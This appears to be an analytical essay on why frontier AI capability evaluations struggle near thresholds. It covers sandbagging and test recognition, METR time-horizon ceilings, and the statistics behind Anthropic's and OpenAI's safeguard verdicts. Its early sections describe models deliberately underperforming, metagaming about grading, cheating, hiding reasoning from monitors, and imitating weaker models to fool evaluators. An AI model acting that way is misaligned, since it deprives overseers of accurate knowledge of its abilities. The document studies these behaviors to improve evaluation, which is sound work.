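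Ordinary models can also hold back if a prompt tells them to. Van der Weij and colleagues showed that leading models could do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while performing normally elsewhere, as *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) recounts. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which researchers measured models' normal scores on MMLU and then told the models to aim for particular levels of accuracy. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more prone to sandbagging. Both results concern what models can do on request, and answering incorrectly when told to is arguably just obedience.

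There is less evidence that models do this on their own initiative. In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5 would underperform in some tests to avoid losing capabilities that would help it achieve a long-term goal. But goals in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) significantly influenced its deceptive behavior, according to *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*. METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning in its own tests and, in its *Progress Report June-August 2025*, judged strategic underperformance unlikely. The same review detected many cases of cheating. A year later, Apollo gave GPT-5.6 Sol an incentive to answer questions incorrectly, and OpenAI reports that the model's accuracy did not drop.

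### Whether models recognize tests

To hold back only during tests, a model has to distinguish them from real use. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they suspect a test. Apollo found such remarks about alignment tests, which examine a model's behavior rather than its ability, in 16% of GPT-5.6 Sol's samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI cautions that the newer model may be less aware of tests or may just show its awareness less. A model can also recognize a test without understanding it. In one of Apollo's sandbagging assessments, GPT-5.6 Sol was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples.

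OpenAI tracks a broader behavior it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. OpenAI uses another model to flag examples in GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning. They were very rare in simulated ordinary use and much more common in some tests, particularly those with impossible coding tasks. OpenAI says evaluators can treat affected tests much like tests whose questions the model saw during training. On some tests, the model metagamed much less openly by the end of training, and OpenAI warns that such reasoning may not stay visible.

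Test-like wording doesn't necessarily change how well a model performs. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave gpt-oss-20b the same tasks worded as exam questions and as everyday requests. The exam wording lengthened the model's reasoning by hundreds of characters, sometimes by more than a thousand, but any gains in accuracy were small or inconsistent. On code-fixing tasks, it improved the formatting of the answers but not the fixes themselves. The exam prompts also asked the model to show its work, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of recognizing a test. It also covers only one fairly small model.

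### Why a hidden ability gives no warning

*Propensities Please* (2026) shows how small a change can separate a low score from a high one. The researchers tell a model that a high score on a dangerous-capability evaluation would lead the developer to modify it, and that it should covertly underperform on such evaluations. They then give it harmless questions, either alone or with a short note presenting them as part of a fictional "Research Sabotage Assessment Battery". A model that follows the instructions will do well without the note and badly with it.

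Suppose the model in the invented case can solve 28 of the 40 networks (70%), but solves only 8 (20%) if it recognizes them as practice networks. Repeating the test gives about 20% each time. Extra time and better tools may not help either, because the model isn't short of them. Then somebody uses it against a real company, where it sees no sign of a test, and it performs at 70%. The model had this ability during the evaluation, but the evaluators never varied whether it could tell it was being tested.

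A hidden ability that appears only under a certain condition resembles brittle fracture more than either kind of cliff, because the score curve doesn't steepen as the condition approaches. An engineer knows that more load will eventually break the material, but an evaluator may have no idea what triggers the ability.

A model that recognizes only some tests would give evaluators more evidence. With the numbers above, its average score would fall smoothly from 70% to 20% as it recognized more of the networks, and would drop below the pass mark once it recognized more than 40% of them. Evaluators could compare runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. The runs would have to be on the same tasks, since the networks that look most artificial might also be the hardest.

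### Looking for signs in the answers

One method comes from psychologists who check whether patients are faking memory loss. On a multiple-choice test, someone who knows nothing should score about as well as someone guessing. Someone who scores well below that must know many of the answers to avoid them. On 100 questions with four options each, pure guessing gives 25 correct answers on average, and 15 or fewer only about 1% of the time.

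Unlike these patients, small language models told to underperform favor particular answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers, according to *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026). Llama-3-8B, for example, complied largely by choosing answers by position. Evaluators can check for this by shuffling the options, but *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* acknowledges that a sophisticated model could imitate a weaker model's pattern of answers as well as its accuracy. A model trying to stay just under a pass mark would also not need to score below chance.

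Reading the model's reasoning is another option. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) suggests that this could catch models that intend to underperform but fail to do so, and that tests with structured outputs, such as code, may be more reliable than multiple-choice ones. Reading the reasoning works only while models can't disguise it. OpenAI measures a related skill by telling models to follow rules in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was about 5,000 tokens long, GPT-5.6 Sol managed this 1.3% of the time, up from 0.4% for GPT-5.5. AISI found that the model could not yet reliably sustain subtle hidden reasoning without being detected.

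Testing only a model's behavior also has a limit in principle. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, describes evaluators and models by the distinctions they can draw between inputs. A model that can't tell two inputs apart has to treat them the same way, and a thorough evaluator who can tell them apart will notice. But if the model draws every distinction the evaluator draws, and more, it can answer as though it lacked the extra ones. Mahran proves that no evaluator who sees only behavior can detect an exact imitation of a weaker model. A safety case based only on behavior therefore has to assume that the model cooperated.

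The proof assumes that the model has accurate information about what its evaluator can distinguish. It leaves open whether a real model could work out a perfect imitation, and Llama-3-8B's imitation was far from perfect. But the result undermines the idea that asking enough questions will eventually expose any model that is holding back.

### Training the ability back out

The main reply is that evaluators can change the model as well as question it. *Below-Chance Blindness* cites a 2024 experiment in which Tice and colleagues recovered hidden ability by adding random noise to a model. Noise normally makes a model worse, so a higher score is suspicious. Evaluators can also train the model on the task by rewarding correct answers or showing it examples. If the model already has the ability, a little training may be enough to bring it out. Mahran lists the recovery of locked abilities among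 the published findings that the theory has to explain. The impossibility proof doesn't rule this out, because training produces a different model, which may no longer conceal anything.

But removing a lock that researchers installed is only partial evidence that training can undo concealment a model develops by itself, which may be harder to reverse. Rewarding good answers also achieves nothing if the model never produces one. Evaluators then have to supply examples, and for the most dangerous tasks they may not have any.

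A large gain after brief training suggests that the model already had the ability, but a gain after longer training may mean it learned something new. Evaluators can check by giving the same training to a model they know to be weak. If training produces no gain, as with gpt-oss and hacking, evaluators can't tell whether the model has little hidden ability or was trained too little.

Outside testers may not be able to try any of this, because adding noise requires access to the model's weights and training requires at least a service that can change them. The developer has both. METR says that if future models show far less cheating and other bad behavior, the developer's training may have taught them to evade detection, and that ruling this out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

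## When a model exceeds what the test can measure

Evaluators can also end up without a usable result when a model honestly solves nearly everything they give it. Every test has a ceiling, a level of ability above which it can't distinguish between models or set an upper limit on their ability. Leading models have reached the ceiling of MMLU, the academic exam in Gringras's experiment. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it in 2020, and the leading models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so an honest model can't score much higher. This problem is common. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 showed high or very high saturation, meaning that the best systems' scores had bunched together, which can happen below a perfect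 score.

Scores near a ceiling look deceptively precise because the random error of a percentage shrinks toward either end of the scale. If the model in the invented case solved 39 of its 40 networks, the 95% interval would run from about 87% to 99.6%, less than half as wide as the interval for a score of 17. But a model that can barely solve the hardest networks and a far stronger one could both score 39, and the interval can't be used to tell them apart.

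Ceilings cause the most trouble for rule-out tests. These tests are easier than the real task, so a steadily improving model should reach the top score some time before it becomes dangerous. During that time, evaluators can't show that the model is below the threshold, but they also have no good evidence that it is above it.

### METR's curve

METR's time horizon covers a much wider range of ability than most benchmarks, because its tasks take people anywhere from a second to about 30 hours. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure to express what models can do in human terms. Each task has a length *t*, the time a human expert needs to complete it. METR assumes that a model's chance of success follows the curve

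P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The number *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the expression inside σ is zero, and the probability is 50%. The number β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Under this formula, the odds of success are (h/t)^β. With β = 1, a model has odds of 1 to 2, or a 33% chance, on a task twice as long as its horizon, and odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance, on a task a quarter as long as its horizon. METR chooses the *h* and β that make the model's actual successes and failures most likely, and reads the 80% time horizon off the fitted curve.

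The task lengths are uncertain too. METR averages the times of the people who completed a task, and if nobody did, a researcher estimates the time. METR's analysis suggests that about 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and that about 80% of the researchers' estimates fall within a factor of 4.

### Why the last few failures matter so much

Suppose a test has 60 tasks, ten each of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours, and β is fixed at 1. The best-fitting *h* is then the value that makes the expected number of successes equal the actual number.

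| Tasks solved | Estimated time horizon | Estimate with one more task solved |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5.7 hours | 6.2 hours |
| 40 | 14 hours | 16 hours |
| 50 | 43 hours | 50 hours |
| 55 | 105 hours | 137 hours |
| 58 | 294 hours | 609 hours |
| 59 | 609 hours | No finite estimate |

Going from 30 to 31 successes out of 60 raises the estimate by about 9%, while going from 58 to 59 doubles it, to 19 times the length of the longest task in the test. If the model solves all 60 tasks, the estimate has no finite value, because a larger *h* always makes a perfect score slightly more likely.

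In general, one more success raises the natural logarithm of *h* by roughly

1/(β Σ p(1 − p))

where *p* is the model's chance of solving each task and the sum covers all the tasks. A task contributes most to the sum when *p* is near 50%, and almost nothing when the model is nearly certain to solve it. As fewer tasks remain in doubt, the sum shrinks toward zero and the estimate becomes ever more sensitive.

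The upper end of the confidence interval becomes very large before the estimate does. METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping, which means it draws many random samples from its tasks, with repeats, and fits the curve to each sample. Samples that happen to contain few of the model's failures produce very long horizons.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, shows how easily this happens. METR's tasks included 19 that it estimated at more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, as Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. If you draw 19 tasks at random from those 19, with repeats, you get at most one of the five unsolved tasks about 2% of the time. The top 2.5% of samples determine where a 95% interval ends. (METR also resamples task families and individual attempts, so this is only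 a sketch of the mechanism.)

### Claude Opus 4.6 near the ceiling

METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours. On March 3 it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which left the estimate at 11 hours and 59 minutes, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR then tried other reasonable ways of analyzing the same results:

| Change to the analysis | Time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
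| None | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Use only private tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Count every failure on tasks under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Fit a different type of curve | As low as about 8 hours |
| Treat tasks over 8 hours as 8 hours long | About 10 to 11 hours |
| Correct for errors in the task lengths | Roughly 8 hours, but possibly anywhere from 5 to 12 |

The 50% horizon falls in the third row, even though the model gets credit for more successes, because one curve has to fit all the tasks. Failures on tasks of a few minutes therefore affect the estimate for tasks that take days. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, which would be almost impossible under a steep curve. The fitted curve is therefore shallow, so it also falls slowly among the long tasks and crosses 50% late. Without the easy failures, the curve can be steeper, and the 80% horizon nearly doubles,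 to over two hours, while the 50% horizon falls. METR's figures imply that β rises from about 0.6 to 0.95, which would cut the predicted success rate on a 30-hour task from about 37% to 24%.

The drop on private tasks comes almost entirely from five public AI research tasks in a benchmark called RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 did far better on them than Opus 4.5, in one case going from no successes to 100%. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are genuine. METR suspects the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. Joel Becker of METR made the same point to Lee, estimating that one task more or less could have moved the original estimate from 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20.

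When METR removed the public tasks, the estimates for most other models changed by only 5% to 10%, compared with 40% for Opus 4.6. The curve-fitting mistake also affected recent models more than earlier ones. This resembles Katz's main finding that a system on a cliff becomes sensitive to everything at once. It happens here because the sum of p(1 − p) in the formula is small near the ceiling, which magnifies every influence on the estimate, including a changed task, a corrected error or a lucky run. The evidence on elicitation did not show sensitivity to different influences peaking at the same point.

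### How much progress the interval can hide

METR (2026) found in January that time horizons had doubled about every 4.3 months since 2023. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent reanalysis, also estimates 4.3 months, with a range of 3.7 to 5.1. At that rate, a factor-of-two uncertainty in a model's time horizon is equivalent to about 4.3 months of progress.

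According to METR (2026), its intervals have usually run from about half the estimate to twice the estimate. That range is two doublings, which models normally take about 9 months to cross. Opus 4.6 could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.7 doublings, which normally takes about 16 months.

Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable, because the models attempt the same tasks and part of the error cancels. Evaluators could be fairly sure that Opus 4.6 was better than Opus 4.5 without knowing by how much. But a capability threshold is a fixed level of ability, and evaluators can rule out that a model has reached it only if the upper end of the model's interval is below it.

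Suppose a developer had chosen a time horizon of 40 hours as its pass mark. In January, METR's interval for Opus 4.5 ended at about 12 hours, so the test would have ruled out 40 hours. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR's interval for it ended at 66 hours. The estimate had grown 2.25-fold, from 5.3 to 12 hours, while the upper end of the interval had grown more than fivefold. METR corrected its curve fitting between the two measurements, but that accounts for little of the change. On the existing trend, the estimate would have taken another seven and a half months to reach 40 hours. The verdict would still have changed within one release, from "has not reached" to "cannot be shown to be below", mostly because the test had too few tasks hard enough to measure Opus 4.6.

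### A verdict from sixteen researchers

Opus 4.6 also reached the limit of what Anthropic's own automated tests could measure. A model reached Anthropic's threshold for AI research at the time if it could do the whole job of a junior researcher who works for the company entirely remotely. The tests had been enough to rule this out for earlier models but not for Opus 4.6, so Anthropic asked 16 of its researchers whether the model met the threshold. They said no, and Anthropic based its verdict on their answer.

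It makes sense to ask them because the threshold describes their own workplace. They could judge the model on real projects that depend on colleagues, unwritten knowledge and changing goals, which benchmark tasks mostly leave out. A model could pass every self-contained test and still be a poor substitute for a junior colleague, and the people working beside it would notice.

The answer is still much weaker evidence than a failed rule-out test. Even if all 16 said no, a random sample of that size is compatible with up to 17% of the staff saying yes. Asking more people would narrow that range, but it wouldn't correct an error they share. For instance, if the researchers use a model mostly for short tasks, none of them may know what it could do with a week and a better scaffold. The same problem arises with the National Academies' second batch of devices, which may all have the same flaw, so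 adding another device doesn't help. The researchers also work for the company whose model would need stronger safeguards if they said yes.

A survey also has no score that outsiders can track. If the next model is twice as good and 16 people again say no, nobody can tell from the answers how far below the threshold it is.

### From a 16-hour limit to a working week

On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. That limit is about half the length of METR's longest tasks.

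A month later, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5 before its release. METR chose 38 of its hardest software tasks to quickly set an upper limit on the model's capabilities. The model generally beat the early Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve. METR concluded that it could not set an upper limit with these tasks, and that it would need more hard tasks to set one by testing alone.

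METR still concluded that Mythos 5 was "likely unable to fully and reliably automate R&D" for frontier projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on weaknesses the model showed in the tests. The model sometimes misread nuanced instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and misjudged which information mattered most. METR also relied on the long-term trend, which the results seemed to fit, and on a small amount of information from Anthropic. It said a more confident assessment would need more time, more evaluations and more information from the company.

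The trend is more robust than any single estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human completion times. A systematic error as large as the differences between people changed individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that affects all the tasks equally shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope.

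A trend doesn't solve the problem of a ceiling, however, because the question is whether a new model has departed from the trend. It is also unclear which trend to extend. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* finds that four growth curves describe the past data equally well. Steady exponential growth would bring a one-month horizon in about September 2028, while accelerating growth would bring it in November 2027. Another curve, which levels off, almost never reaches one month.

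METR published new measurements on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old one. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

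A working week is 40 hours, two and a half times the old 16-hour limit. But more than six months passed between the notice and the new suite, long enough for a 16-hour horizon to grow to about 45 hours at the earlier rate of progress. METR evaluated both Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol during that time.

The update also includes tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that models designed new AI evaluations in one task and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

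These failures could restore some ability to rule out dangerous capabilities. If AI research can't be automated without good judgment about what to study, a test of that judgment is a bottleneck test, and models are still failing it. But people have to grade the results, and they may disagree. It is also unclear how closely designing evaluations and scoring philosophy resemble the judgment that AI research needs. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the tasks but said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

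### Where the comparison with the copper rod fails

METR's *estimate* has a cliff of the second kind. Like the strain in Katz's copper rod, it rises more and more steeply toward a limit, where it has no finite value. There is also the same sort of warning, because the interval widens before the estimate disappears.

A model that solves every task in a test still has a definite ability to do harder ones, and it may be only slightly better than the model before it. The longer tasks in the November update measured ability that the old suite could not. Even in March, Cotra could point to AI agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler, though not perfectly, projects that would each take a person weeks or months. These jobs were unusually well specified, but they showed that agents could do some tasks longer than the longest in METR's suite.

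The knowledge-oriented cliff edge that Takada and colleagues described at Fukushima is a closer match, because the evidence there also covered only part of the range of what it described. The main difference is that the seismologists didn't realize their records fell short, whereas METR published its intervals and then posted a notice at the point where it stopped trusting its results. A benchmark scored in percent gives less warning, since 97% with a narrow interval looks like an excellent measurement.

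The time horizon itself may stop being a useful measure of ability. A model that could do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon, so the horizon may grow without limit while the underlying ability approaches an ordinary level. Cotra suspects the concept starts to break down at several weeks of work. Nobody can usefully split an hour of debugging among ten people, but teams routinely divide a year-long software project into pieces that take a few weeks each. If AI agents could do the same, a model that reliably completed 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because somebody has to understand how the pieces fit together. If it did work, the model's ability would still be well defined, but hours of human work would be the wrong unit for it.

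### Whether harder tests remove the limit

Adding harder tasks raises the limit of what a test can measure, but newer models can soon reach the new limit, as METR has found. In late January it expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. (Cotra's count of 19 excludes tasks of exactly eight hours.) The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Three weeks later METR added Opus 4.6, whose interval now ends at 5.5 times its estimate.

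Each doubling of the longest task length keeps the benchmark useful for roughly one more doubling time. Lee suggests adding tasks of 40, 80 and 160 hours, and expects them to keep the benchmark useful for at least a couple more years. At 4.3 months per doubling, however, extending the longest tasks from 30 hours to 160 would add only about ten months.

Such tasks are also hard to calibrate. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take a month off to do it. METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks. It estimated the rest, and as tasks get longer, more of the scale will depend on such estimates.

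The scale can also be uneven between its ends. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how difficult each of METR's 228 tasks was for AI and compared that with how long the task takes humans. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes, so a slight improvement in a model within that range produces a large jump in its time horizon. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

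That is close to a cliff of the first kind, and it comes entirely from converting ability to hours. If tasks of several days contain another flat stretch, a model's horizon could jump from days to weeks with little real change in ability, crossing any pass mark in between. Nguyen and Fithian suggest plotting difficulty against human time whenever a benchmark adds longer tasks, so that readers can see such stretches.

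Adding longer tasks helps even less with measuring high reliability, which matters because a model that succeeds half the time can't replace a research team. METR estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, so every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

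Some researchers look for evidence of ability above a benchmark's ceiling without building a harder one. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether the records of a model's attempts still reveal differences in ability when the scores no longer do. For example, two models may both solve a task, but one directly and the other after many false starts. The paper warns that these methods can fail when new models bring a change of paradigm, which is when evaluators would need them most.

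*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) proposes giving agents a few large, realistic tasks and letting people clear incidental obstacles, such as a login check, so that a trivial failure doesn't hide what the agent can do. The paper aims to find an upper bound, meaning the best performance an agent can achieve. The results can give useful early warning, but they don't set the upper limit needed to rule out a dangerous capability, because an agent that completes one month-long project may be able to do a good deal more.

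Instead of testing models on tasks, evaluators can also look at the effects of AI inside a company. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal information about how much its models were speeding up its research. This kind of evidence has no test ceiling because research speed has no maximum score. But it is open to interpretation, and METR and Anthropic's researchers were both very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion as they could check a benchmark result by rerunning the test.

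## What decided real verdicts close to a threshold

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter protections than any of its earlier models. Its policy at the time sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 meant making the model's weights harder to steal and blocking requests for help with weapons. A model reached the capability threshold for ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Perrigo called the launch the policy's first real test in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

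Anthropic decided that it could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold. It judged a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, to be below it. Anthropic published many of the scores and pass marks for both models, so readers can check how close each one came.

### A ratio of 2.53 against a bar of 2.8

The test that most closely matched the threshold's wording was an uplift trial, which measures how much better people do with a model than without it. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

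| Group | Average score | Uplift over the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| With Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

In its threat analysis, Anthropic had treated an uplift of 2.8 or less as acceptable risk and 5 or more as significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic added the safeguards anyway because the result was "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3".

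With so few participants, 2.53 and 2.8 are hard to tell apart. If the ± figures describe the spread between participants, and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for Opus 4's uplift runs from roughly 1.8 to 3.6. If they describe the uncertainty of the averages, the interval is wider. Even with the narrower interval, about 30% of repeats of the study would give a ratio above 2.8 if the true value were 2.53. The ratio would also have been above 2.8 if two people in the control group had each scored 12 points lower, because a ratio is sensitive to small changes in a small denominator.

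The trial could raise concern about a model, but it couldn't place one in the top category, which required a fivefold uplift. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans from everyone else would have produced only a fourfold uplift. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a raw uplift of 0.8, was also impossible to meet if it means the difference between the two averages, which could be at most 0.75.

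So a pass-or-fail decision at 2.8 would have been unreliable, but Anthropic treated a near miss as a reason for safeguards. A repeat that gave 2.9 would only have strengthened the case for the safeguards it adopted. Changing the verdict would have required a score well below 2.53, perhaps near Sonnet 4's 1.70. (The same rough calculation gives Sonnet 4 an interval from 1.2 to 2.5, all of it under the bar.) In effect, the company lowered its cutoff to a value it didn't state. If that value was 2.0, about one repeat in ten would have fallen below it.

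### Pass marks that settled nothing

The uplift trial was one of many tests, and the others gave mixed results. The first three rows in this table concern biological weapons, and the last two whether the models could do software work by themselves.

| Test | Pass mark | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1, best of five attempts | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
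| Long virology task 2, any success in five attempts | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | Beat experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Hard software repairs | More than half of 42 | 16.6 | 15.4 |
| Removing near-duplicate data | 20% of attempts succeed | 32.6% | 27.6% |

Opus 4 scored above the upper mark once and between the two marks once on the virology tasks. It scored far below the mark on the knowledge questions, and slightly below two older Claude models, though Anthropic thought the human grading made that test unreliable. Deloitte's biosecurity staff spent three days probing the models in an assessment that had no pass mark. They found substantially increased risk in parts of the weapons pathway, along with critical errors that would have stopped many actors.

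Sonnet 4's verdict is harder to explain from the table. The model scored above 50% on both virology tasks, so the test did not rule out dangerous capability. Anthropic's rule for scores in that middle zone was to evaluate further, and the further evidence (the uplift trial and Deloitte's probing) suggested the model was below the threshold. A company that gave the virology tasks more weight could have concluded from the same results that the model "cannot be shown to be below" the threshold.

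Both models passed the mark on the data task. Anthropic then declared the test saturated and no longer valid for ruling anything out, and its verdict on autonomy stayed the same. Luck could easily explain Sonnet 4's result of 8 successes in 29 attempts, since a model with a true success rate of exactly 20% would do at least that well about one time in five. But Anthropic's reason for discounting both models' results was saturation rather than luck. Retiring an easy test is sensible if harder ones replace it, as the software repairs and a set of AI research tasks did here. But if a company drops a pass mark when models reach it, reaching the mark can't suddenly change the verdict and gives little warning.

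Anthropic's elicitation was fairly thorough. Anthropic gave the models search and biology tools, refined its prompts after studying failures and, where it could, used versions without safeguards. However, on the first virology task the ordinary release versions outscored the versions without safeguards, even though removing safeguards is the more obvious way to draw out an ability.

The choice of scoring method mattered more. On a set of questions about creative biology, Opus 4 averaged 0.45 per answer, but scored 0.81 if only the best of 30 answers counted. Anthropic used the average, reasoning that an attacker couldn't tell which answer was right. It had no clear pass mark for this test either, so it checked whether the new models did about as well as the previous one. It warned that such comparisons can have a "frog-boiling effect", in which gradual changes hide the crossing of an important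 threshold.

### Precaution at OpenAI and Google

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer. It was the first product the company treated as High in biology. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and it described the decision as precautionary. It gave much the same reason in February 2026, when it first treated a model as High in cybersecurity, the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI did not present a single score as decisive in either case.

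OpenAI also made its biology decision without a human uplift trial, the kind of evidence that came closest to settling Anthropic's decision. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers that month and found one only at Anthropic. The two companies had different evidence but took nearly the same position, that they could not rule out the danger and would act as if it were present.

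A few weeks later, OpenAI decided that gpt-oss was *below* High in biology, even though a version it had specially trained beat experts on one written test. A good technical reason for the difference is that this version was weaker overall than o3, an earlier OpenAI model itself rated below High. But a precautionary "High" would also have been a strong argument against releasing gpt-oss at all, because no filter can protect a model whose weights anyone can download. With ChatGPT agent, OpenAI could add filters and still release on schedule. The published results don't show whether this difference affected the decision.

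For some capabilities, Google also sets an early-warning level below the critical level. If a model reaches it, Google considers it possible that a version released in the next few months will reach the critical level. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the early-warning level for cyberattacks in 2025. Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level, and responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. A false alarm at the early-warning level leads to some extra testing, so random error matters less there than at the critical level.

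### Three ways to measure help with biology

Soon after the Opus 4 decision, Ho and Berg (2025) asked in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* whether such tests show that a model could enable an amateur to develop a bioweapon. Anthropic itself called text-based trials much weaker proxies for the real world and was unsure how much hands-on laboratory skill matters compared with knowledge. Two studies from February 2026 measured the two separately.

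*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) measured knowledge and computer work. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47, who had scientific training and could program but were new to biology, did longer computer tasks, usually one each. Several of the eight benchmarks were from the same families as those Anthropic had used to test Opus 4. People with language models were about four times as accurate as people with only the internet.

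*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in a physical laboratory, where 153 novices attempted the steps of viral reverse genetics, a method of producing a virus from genetic material. The main outcome, which the researchers fixed in advance, was completing cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Of the 77 people with a language model, 4 completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet. The ratio of the success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

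Applying Anthropic's bar of 2.8 to all three trials shows how much depends on the outcome. (The bar belongs to Anthropic's trial, and the other two studies did not use it.)

| What people had to produce | Success with a model relative to success without | Position against a bar of 2.8 |
|---|---|---|
| A written plan | 2.53 | Slightly below |
| Correct answers and computer work | About 4 | Above |
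| A virus in the laboratory | 0.79 | Far below |

Chance can't explain much of the gap between the last two rows. For the laboratory trial to reach 2.8, 15 people with a model would have had to succeed instead of 4. A developer who thinks the threshold is about knowledge would add safeguards based on the second row. One who thinks it is about finished weapons could cite the third row to argue against adding safeguards.

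The laboratory outcome is closer to the wording of Anthropic's threshold, which refers to creating and deploying weapons. But so few people succeeded in either group that the trial is compatible with models making people a quarter as likely to succeed or more than twice as likely. An attacker might also have more time and several attempts, or might need help with only one difficult step. The models in the trial date from mid-2025. In September 2026, Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon. For Opus 4, it had only been unable to rule this out.

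In the laboratory study, a small change in the analysis also moved a result across a threshold. Among everyone who entered the trial, people with a model were 1.25 times as likely to succeed at cell culture, with a P value of 0.059. Among those who stayed for the full study, the ratio was nearly the same, at 1.28, but the P value was 0.025. By the usual convention, only a P value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant, so the effect is significant only if the analysis excludes people who left early.

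### A factor just under two

Anthropic's threshold for AI research specifies a doubling of the pace of progress, and in 2026 the estimates were almost exactly at that level.

In August, Anthropic told the public that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

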